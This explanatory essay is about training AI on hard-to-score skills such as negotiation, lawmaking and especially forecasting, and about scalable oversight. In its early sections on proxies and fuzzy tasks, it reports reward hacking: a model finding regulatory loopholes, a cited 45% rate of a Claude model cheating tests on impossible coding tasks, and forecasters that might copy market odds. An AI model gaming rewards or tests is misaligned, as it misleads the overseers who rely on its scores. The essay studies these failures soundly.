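# Training AI in negotiation, compromise, lawmaking and foresight, and supervising it by amplification

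## Skills without criteria and the signals that could train them

An AI system learns a task from a training signal, which is any measure of how good its output was, such as a label, score, vote or payoff. This signal is easy to get for programming, where code passes or fails its tests, and for chess, where a game ends in a win, loss or draw. It is harder to get for negotiating a deal, brokering a compromise, drafting a law or foreseeing the consequences of an event. There are few written standards for doing these things well, the people who are good at them can't fully explain how they do it, and the results tend to arrive late, be disputed or never arrive at all.

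Researchers have trained AI systems on all four skills anyway, using whatever signal they could find. Many of these systems are large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. In a separate line of work, researchers try to build a better signal by giving AI help to the overseer, the person or system whose judgement supplies the signal. Whether this can improve training on a skill that its holder can't put into words depends partly on what such a skill consists of.

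### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she rides just as well even if her explanation is entirely wrong. His better-known version of the line, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell".

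Polanyi also offered an explanation for this. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts that she isn't attending to. He called the first kind of knowing focal and the second subsidiary, and he held that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once. If she turned her whole attention to the muscular acts, she could no longer ride properly. So an expert who stops to list what she is doing may leave things out, and she also disturbs the performance she is trying to describe.

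Polanyi argued that people can teach each other to ride bicycles even though the teacher can't put all of the skill into words. Instruction works, he said, only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow it and in doing so discovers something the teacher never managed to say. He granted that motion studies can pick out some of the elementary acts in a skill. But people could ride before anyone made such a study, and someone who has learned all the fragments still has to work out how to coordinate them. His concession makes tacitness a matter of degree, since experts can put some of what they know into words, and how much will vary from skill to skill.

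Polanyi thought that intellectual skills work the same way: a medical student who has read about the symptoms still has to learn at the bedside how to apply them. There is some experimental evidence for this in negotiation. *Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four methods of training negotiators with a baseline of experience alone. Observational learning (watching others negotiate) and analogical learning (comparing cases) both led to deals that were better for both parties than the baseline. Didactic teaching made no significant difference. The people who learned by observation improved the most but were the least able to articulate the principles that had helped them. Polanyi would have predicted roughly this, though a trainee's failure to explain a skill in an essay is weak evidence that nobody could.

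### Imitation, reinforcement and proxies

A learning machine doesn't need the rules in words either, only examples or a score. In imitation, developers show a model examples of good work and adjust it to make it more likely to produce the same words in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation gives the model a specific response to learn, while learning from feedback shows it what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

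Reinforcement learning and imitation can produce very different results when circumstances change. Lambert recounts an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to follow written directions through city streets. The training used absolute directions (north, east), and the test used relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation cut it to 1.3%. Navigation has a right answer at each step, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would work for negotiation. But it does suggest that a model trained to imitate transcripts of great negotiators could learn to reproduce them without learning to negotiate.

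Reinforcement learning needs a way to score outputs. In mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. No such program exists for most writing, so people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. That prediction becomes the score. This approach is attractive for tacit skills because a rater can pick the better of two answers without saying why. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify and to preferences that people often can't express.

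The score, however, is only a measurable proxy for what people want. Suppose an output's score *S* is *V* + *E*, where *V* is its real value and *E* is the reward model's error. Training for high *S* favors both high *V* and high *E*. If raters slightly prefer long answers, the reward model learns that preference. Since it is easier to write a longer answer than a better one, a growing share of the improvement in *S* comes from *E*. After enough training, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

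The standard defence is to penalise the model for drifting from an earlier, trusted version. The total reward is the reward model's score minus λ times a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from that version's. The model hardly learns anything if λ is large, and it learns the proxy's errors if λ is small. The penalty limits the damage, but it contains no information about *V*, so tuning λ cannot recover the goal.

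Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists it among the documented failures of training on human feedback. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies it using regulations, which resemble reward functions because both set measurable thresholds and only partly state their intent. The researchers took 32 real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that had later closed them, and trained a language model to score well in a simulation of each, without asking it to look for loopholes. On average, its strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments.

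Training accounts for only part of that figure, since the original model already matched 54% when the researchers sampled it the same number of times. The simulation was also simplified. Liu and colleagues fixed the consequences of each action in advance because, in their view, people and language models give inconsistent rewards when they judge societal consequences directly.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and flawed judges

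How badly a proxy can mislead depends on whether anyone can spot the error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute offer useful terms for this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), building on a distinction by the researcher Jan Leike.

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as working out the implications of a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they'd struggle to specify what makes something a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" only when the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically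 flawed.

"Systematically" is the important word in that definition. Random mistakes tend to cancel when a developer hires more raters, but if the raters all lean the same way, hiring more only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, so a poll of them would have shown strong agreement on something false. Physicists corrected the error because they could test the idea. Researchers correct errors less well in fields where tests are harder to run, such as psychology.

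Training a model on human ratings also makes those ratings worse evidence of correctness. The model learns to avoid the errors that raters catch, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the ones they miss. Models can game crisp tasks too, but a careful reviewer can usually find the cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

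Bowkis and colleagues were writing about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. They don't classify negotiation, compromise, lawmaking or foresight, so applying their terms to those skills goes beyond what they claim.

The extension also needs care, because "tacit" and "fuzzy" mean different things. A skill is tacit when the performer can't state its rules, and fuzzy when the judge has no clear criterion for it. A chess master may be unable to say why a move felt right, but nobody disputes the result of the game, and a program can learn chess from that result alone. So a tacit skill isn't necessarily hard to train. It is hard when nobody can score its results reliably, which is true of the four skills to very different degrees.

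### What each skill lacks

Foresight has the best training signals of the four skills because forecasts can be checked against what happened, and people who otherwise disagree can usually agree on whether a central bank raised interest rates. A one-month forecast can be scored in a month, but a forecast about 2060 can't be scored in time to train anything, and some of the most useful questions can never be scored, such as what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups futurism with philosophy and some forms of political debate. He argues that people in these fields can't rely mainly on experiments or formal proof and have to evaluate claims by "just thinking about it", and that humanity's record of reaching consensus that way is comparatively poor. Short-range foresight is therefore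 close to a crisp task, while long-range foresight looks like a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

A negotiation ends in a deal or no deal, often within hours, and a deal usually has terms that one can count, but there is no baseline to judge them against. The sale price of a house doesn't show the most that the buyer would have paid, so one can't tell from it whether the seller negotiated well or just had a keen buyer. Researchers can supply a baseline by inventing a game and assigning each side its values, but then they are measuring skill at the game. People also disagree somewhat about what counts as success. A negotiator who takes nearly all of the surplus (what the parties gain from a deal compared with having no deal) has done brilliantly by one standard, but may have ruined a business relationship.

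Labels for compromise are plentiful, but their meaning is disputed. A mediator can show a draft agreement to the people concerned and count how many accept it the same afternoon. But people may accept a text because it is vague or because they are tired, and a draft that pleases 80% of a group may do so at the expense of the other 20%. No measurement settles which pattern of approval is fair. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that in a pluralistic society "there is no objective definition of equity", but a mediator needs at least a working definition to know whether she has succeeded.

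Lawmaking is the hardest of these skills to judge. A few parts of drafting are easy to check, such as whether a bill uses its defined terms consistently, but it is much harder to tell whether the law is any good. Rittel and Webber went as far as to say that policies on social problems can't be meaningfully correct or false. That seems too strong for a law with one narrow, measurable aim, but fair for most of the laws that people argue about. Even if laws can be judged this way, governments seldom check how they turned out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, rates how well its members evaluate laws after passing them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for primary laws was 1.34 in 2024, up from 0.89 in 2014. Only 7 of 38 countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws, and 14 have no requirement at all.

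These scores rate government practice, not the number of laws evaluated, but a statute may never get a label. The OECD warns that without a systematic approach, governments may choose what to evaluate for political reasons or in response to failures. A model trained on such evaluations would learn from an unrepresentative sample of laws.

### Where a signal could come from

Expert examples are the most direct source. Parliaments publish their statutes, and a negotiation can leave a transcript. These records show what the expert did but not what she noticed, so the model has to infer the rest, as Polanyi's pupil does. Human ratings cost less than expert work and cover more ground, but the model also learns the raters' mistakes. Real outcomes are the best signal where they exist because they don't depend on anyone's taste, but a statute's outcomes may take decades to appear and be hard to separate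 from the effects of other changes. Game payoffs are instant and exact because someone invented them. Votes come from the people who have to live with the result, but they measure approval, which is not quite the same as how good the compromise is.

A newer option is to have another model do the judging. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model critiques and revises its own outputs against a set of written principles, and the critiques supply the training signal. This requires much less human labelling, but the result depends on how good the principles are. More generally, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, and have a model apply it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a weakness in this approach. The judging model has to settle on one reading of a contested term, and even a clear definition can leave many borderline cases. For example,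 a policy may define harmful content clearly without setting a threshold for how much harm is enough to count. Tacit skills present an earlier difficulty, because the expert best placed to write the rubric can't explain how she does the task.

The remaining source is a human overseer assisted by AI. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work the overseer could not judge unaided. Most methods use AI to help the overseer judge, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones or having two AI systems argue opposite sides.

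Nobody yet knows how far such help can go. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the easier questions will still call for judgement. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how these techniques could help average online crowd-workers evaluate new string theory research. A skilled negotiator may have nothing like the derivation that a string theorist can give the assistants to work through.

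## Foresight: training on events that have resolved

Anyone can check a short-range forecast once the outcome is known, so forecasting is a good test of whether a model can learn a tacit skill from results alone.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the passage of time as a source of free supervision and contrast it with using a second model as a judge. The judge has the same information as the model it scores, so it can add its own biases but no new facts. Whoever checks a forecast after the event knows the outcome, which the forecaster couldn't have known.

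A language model's knowledge stops roughly where its training data stops, so developers can ask it to predict events from the following month once they know the outcomes themselves. They can collect thousands of these events and train on all of them at once, which makes waiting for outcomes less of a problem.

### From dated news to a reward

Developers pick a cutoff date, say 1 October, and have a language model write questions from news articles published before it, such as whether a certain company will announce a merger by the end of the month. The model being trained can't see anything published after the cutoff. It receives the question along with some earlier articles, or a search tool that returns only such articles, then reasons in writing and gives a probability. A separate model with access to later news determines whether the event happened, and a formula scores the probability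 against the outcome.

The update compares several attempts by the model at the same question, each with different reasoning. Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 40%, 55%, 60% and 80%, and the merger goes ahead. The last two score above the group's average, so training makes their reasoning more likely and that of the other two less likely. On a single question, this may reward a lucky overestimate. Over thousands of questions, luck tends to cancel out, leaving the habits that forecast well on average.

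The model trains without any examples of good reasoning, which suits forecasting because detailed, correct examples are hard to get from people.

### Why the score has to be proper

The usual score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25.

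Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 1 instead, her penalty is 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.30. The table compares this rule with one that seems more obvious, the distance between forecast and outcome.

| Reported probability (true belief 0.7) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain distance |
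|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty she doesn't have. Under the Brier score she does best by reporting what she believes, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. It holds for any belief. If the belief is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected penalty is

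*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the uncertainty that remains given what the forecaster knows, and she can reduce it only by learning more. If she could sort her 0.7 cases into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, her average penalty would fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

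Turtel and colleagues train with another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training data, so they have an interest in the method's success. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that resolved within days or weeks. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting platform.

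Training improved the model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. It also halved the calibration error, the gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen. By comparison, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239, and a Qwen3 model seven times larger scored 0.211. The gains from training are large, but the untrained model did barely better than answering 50% every time, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting misplaced confidence.

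Yes-or-no questions also give a noisy training signal, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used open questions instead, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model wrote almost 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 news articles, and filtering reduced these to about 52,000. The researchers trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the filtered questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets absent from the training data, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. Its accuracy was lower than that of some of the larger models.

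Chandak and colleagues also found a weakness in the scoring rule. They adapted the Brier score to open questions so that a right answer given with confidence *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². The rule is proper, so a model does best by reporting its confidence accurately, but it may give the model very little reason to form a belief on a hard question. A model whose best guess has a chance *p* of being right can expect to score only *p*². A guess with a 5% chance is worth 0.0025, almost the same as the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained on this rule alone answered "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. When the researchers added a full point for every right answer, the same guess became worth 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

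Both of these systems learned from articles they hadn't searched for themselves, but a good forecaster also has to know what to look up. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made searching part of the training and used events that hadn't happened yet. At eight each evening, its system issues 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the model must search the web at least once before answering each one. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, assigns the rewards and updates the model. After eight days, three small open models had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. The trial was short, though, and a one-day horizon leaves little room for foresight; one sample question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F.

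Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, got more training tasks from longer-running events by having their model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. The model could search only the articles available by each date, and every forecast was scored. This turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training tasks. On 230 later events, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and cut the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors over all the possible answers, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. Spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. Training on one date per event lowered the Brier score only to 0.668, and using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

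Ye and colleagues then asked where the improvement came from. A forecaster can miss evidence that exists, which they call the information gap, or put the wrong probability on the evidence she has, which they call the reporting gap. To separate the two, they gave different models the same fixed sets of articles. Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained model had found than with articles the untrained model had found. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06.

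So the model mostly learned how much weight to give the evidence, arguably the part of forecasting that people find hardest to put into words. But the trained model kept a lead of 0.035 even when neither model saw any articles, which suggests that over half of the reporting gain came from a better default estimate rather than better reading. The trained model still did worse than the crowd's forecasts on the same events.

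### Leaks, overconfidence and convenient questions

The method depends on hiding outcomes from the model, but they leak easily. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer in their own text, even though the instructions to the model writing them forbade this. When the researchers trained on unfiltered questions, the model got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for giveaways. Search engines can also reveal outcomes, because news sites update articles after the publication date and later events affect which results rank highest. OpenForecaster's developers therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of live search, and excluded articles from the month before each question resolved.

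Leaks can also come from the model's memory. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues, who used the same family of models, point out that its developers have reported no official cutoff. They therefore tested only on events after its release in April 2025. The tests in *Future-as-Label* start in February, two months before that release. This makes the result less secure, though it doesn't show that the model remembered any answers.

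Problems like these have misled researchers before. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several reports from 2024 that claimed AI had nearly matched the best human forecasters. Critics then found in them samples that were too small, events the models already knew about, and search results from after the outcome.

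A question can also give something away without containing its answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example "Which company will the US Government buy a >5% stake in by September 2025?", which reveals that a purchase is likely. Their pipeline generates questions from the articles that report the answers, so the wording can reveal that something happened. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by generating questions only from earlier news.

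Live questions rule out most leaks, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models can look up the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events. A model that learns to copy these odds would score well without learning much about the world, which is close to reward hacking.

Training on resolved events can also push a model's forecasts towards 0 and 1. Every outcome is a yes or a no, even when the best possible forecast was 70%. If a model is trained on the same resolved question often enough, it scores best by giving 100% to whatever happened. Lee and colleagues note that this is worst for rare events such as presidential elections, where there are few similar cases to average over. Developers can stop training early or mix in the market's forecast from the time of the question. One earlier team accepted any forecast between the market's price and a point 15 percentage points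 closer to the outcome. If the market's price was 60% and the event happened, the team counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as right. However, a model trained only to match markets will struggle to beat them.

Ye and colleagues traced some of the drift to how the standard algorithm calculates its updates. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.7. Under the Brier score, small differences between the forecasts matter more when the event doesn't happen, so the scores are then about 2.3 times as spread out as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the updates from events that don't happen relative to the updates from events that do.

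According to Ye and colleagues' analysis, training then pulls the model towards a target in which each outcome's probability has been divided by that outcome's spread. Here that target is about 0.84 instead of 0.7, and the imbalance grows as the forecasts rise. In their experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme and worsened the Brier score, while accuracy stayed about the same. The remedy is to skip the division, as OpenForecaster's developers and *Future-as-Label* also did.

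The selection of questions is harder to fix. All of these pipelines keep only questions that a machine can resolve cleanly. OpenForecaster's final set contains only questions with short, unique, non-numeric answers, taken from events that newspapers chose to cover. Turtel and colleagues discarded any question that their checking model couldn't resolve with high confidence. Han and colleagues dropped questions that had no retrievable answer on the following evening, an average of 35.65%. Some of the dropped questions concern events that organisers had postponed or cancelled, so a model trained on the rest could learn to trust schedules too much. Good scores on the remaining questions are also little evidence of how well a model handles disputed or slow-moving matters, which people most often want help with.

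### AI against the best human forecasters

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. For most of the past two years, the best humans were clearly ahead of AI. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still led the AI systems. It projected that AI would pass the wider Metaculus community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. The professionals also beat the bots in the tournament Metaculus ran from January to mid-April.

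By July the gap had closed on another test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, has dataset questions, about series such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, and Cassi's ranked above them on market questions.

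"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the *p*-value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. For xAI and DeepMind the values were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a modest human lead remains possible. The institute also has to extrapolate statistically from superforecasts it last collected in 2024. It plans a new round this autumn.

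Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it isn't neutral, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams, which do better in controlled trials. Some of the market questions also look like dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, produced forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

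An independent analysis by Dominus (2026) bears on the objection about copying. It compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better after a correction for running so many tests. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters' median. The correction is strict, so the analysis could have missed a small but real advantage. Still, if the best human and AI entries are both about as accurate as the market, a system could reach "parity" on these questions by repeating the price.

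Tournaments with live human rivals avoid the problem of the old baseline. An AI from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September, and that others finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Luck can strongly affect one season's ranking. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), which a forecaster who works with Preseen wrote shortly before the win, compares such results to exhibition matches. Overall, the evidence puts the best AI systems about level with the best humans on short-range questions. The autumn round on ForecastBench will probably provide firmer evidence.

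It is unclear how much of this is due to training on outcomes, because the leaderboards rank whole systems. Most of the leading systems put general-purpose models inside a program that breaks up the question, runs searches and combines many forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good program of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Some companies also train on outcomes. Han and colleagues cite work by the start-up Mantic, which trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions.

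*Tetlock Among the Machines* revises its author's earlier view that AI would be held back by its lack of tacit knowledge, the sense of how things tend to go that people acquire by living. He now thinks such judgement matters less in forecasting, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. If he is right, AI may have matched the experts partly by using research in place of tacit knowledge, which may not work for skills where there is less to look up.

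### What a resolved question leaves out

All of this training uses questions that resolve within days, weeks or at most months, but people are already using the resulting systems to forecast much further ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander asked one for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read websites for about five minutes and answered 7%, giving sensible reasons about the number of cold viruses and the slow pace of drug approval. Nobody can score that answer for 14 years. Researchers can check forecasts without outcomes, for instance by testing whether they are consistent with one another, but these checks don't show that skill at forecasting weeks ahead carries over to decades.

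Choosing well also requires a forecast for each option, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Specialists consulted for the post expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

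Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Suppose voters tend to throw out a government when the economy is failing. If the opposition wins, the economy will then probably be weak next year, though the opposition may have done nothing to cause the weakness. A model trained on outcomes would learn this association, and the scoring rule would reward it. Learning what the election itself changes would take further work.

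One approach is to control for many more variables, such as the state of the economy before the vote, until mostly the effect of the choice remains. The institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on to compare the outcomes. This supplies the missing label, but only for a world much simpler than the real one.

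Foresight also involves noticing what to ask. Someone who wondered in January 2020 whether the local hospital had enough masks was showing foresight even before estimating any probabilities. In the training described here, the model is always given the question, and the reward depends only on its answer. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. A proper scoring rule can grade those probabilities once the events resolve, but it gives equally good forecasts of the temperature in Dallas and of a pandemic the same credit. To train a model to distinguish important questions from trivial ones, someone would have to judge which questions were worth asking.

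## Foresight without outcomes: scoring by consistency and agreement

Long-range forecasts and questions about rejected policies have no outcome to train on, so researchers have looked for other ways to score forecasters. They can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, or compare them with other people's. More recent work applies both ideas to language models.

None of this requires the forecaster to explain her reasoning, so it could in principle work for a tacit skill. But a set of answers can be wrong even if it is consistent and everyone agrees on it.

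### Turning a contradiction into a loss

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a country will hold an early election, a 50% chance that the opposition will win if it does, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply a 30% chance of both. At least one of the three numbers is therefore wrong, and we can tell without waiting for the election.

If the model had to buy and sell bets at its own odds, a trader could also make money from the gap. A ticket paying $1 if there is an early election would cost 60 cents. The trader could sell the model a $1 ticket on both events for 40 cents, then buy half a ticket on the early election for 30 cents and a $1 ticket on an opposition win for 50 cents. The model would refund the 50 cents if there were no early election.

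| Outcome | Ticket on both (sold) | Half ticket on election | Ticket on opposition win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early election | +40¢ | −30¢ | 0 | +10¢ |
| Early election, opposition loses | +40¢ | +20¢ | −50¢ | +10¢ |
| Early election, opposition wins | −60¢ | +20¢ | +50¢ | +10¢ |

The trader makes 10 cents whatever happens. If the prices never moved, she could repeat the trade forever, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead calculate the profit she could guarantee against a market whose prices move as she trades. If *p* is the probability that the first two forecasts imply (0.30) and *r* is the forecast for both events (0.40), her guaranteed profit is

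−2 ln(√(*pr*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))).

This is zero when *p* equals *r* and positive otherwise. Here it is about 0.011, just over the 0.01 at which the researchers count a check as failed. The same ten-point gap between 1% and 11% would give a value about five times as large, which seems right because the second forecast is eleven times the first.

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, and another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer. They ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models from 2024, using questions that had already resolved, which let them compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score.

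### How well consistency tracks accuracy

The check on conditional forecasts, such as the election example, had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions a model wrote from news articles. This is encouraging because anyone choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts.

Most of the other checks predicted forecasting accuracy less well. Models that did worse on the check on opposites tended to make worse forecasts on the platform questions (a correlation of 0.60) but slightly better ones on the news questions (−0.36). All ten checks combined had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general test of college subjects had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, a good part of the relationship may exist only because better models are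 better at most things.

All of these correlations come from models not trained to be consistent. A training signal has to keep working once a system is optimized to score well on it, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The researchers built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts on related questions towards agreement. With GPT-4o-mini, this improved consistency on the checks that the program enforced, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

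A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording without knowing anything. The researchers suggest choosing at random from many kinds of check, or having an adversary look for the ones a model will fail. That would make the signal harder to game, but a model could still give a 10% chance of a major war before 2060 and a 90% chance of none, or 60% and 40%, and pass either way.

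Training a forecaster for accuracy may improve its consistency more easily than the reverse. OpenForecaster, which learned from short-range questions with known outcomes, also became much more consistent in its long-term predictions.

Consistency checks are still useful for catching bad forecasts early. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which anyone can use to test a model now. Failing many of them would reveal a problem with a model's forecasts, but passing them all wouldn't show that it can forecast four years ahead.

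### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The other approach compares different people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the median of the other group's forecasts. If she expects the other group to work hard and forecast well, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth.

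Because the method needs no outcome, researchers can use it to ask about cause and effect directly. An ordinary conditional question about deaths under a mask mandate has the same problem as one about the economy after an opposition win, since governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the mandate took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. They then compare the answer with a forecast of deaths without the new mandate.

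Scoring forecasters by agreement rewards honesty only under certain conditions. In one example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can win by all saying zero, all giving the 100 million they found in a quick search, or all doing serious modelling and arriving at 500 million. The lazy solutions disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. The second assumption is strong for a question about the next century, because careful people often disagree about such things.

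A forecaster's best strategy is to ignore private information, such as an article in a language that nobody on the other team speaks. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

That works for an article but much less well for tacit knowledge. A forecaster with an unusually good feel for how a crisis will develop can't convey it in a post on the team's message board. Reciprocal scoring then gives her a reason to leave it out of her forecast, unless she thinks the other team has the same feel. So the method best suits judgement that good forecasters share, whether or not they can explain it.

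### How reciprocal scoring did in practice

Karger and colleagues first tested the incentive on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

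The median score on a standardised error measure, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but clearly better than the controls.

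So people seem to try about as hard when predicting an expert panel's forecasts as when predicting real outcomes. But the 17 superforecasters on that panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

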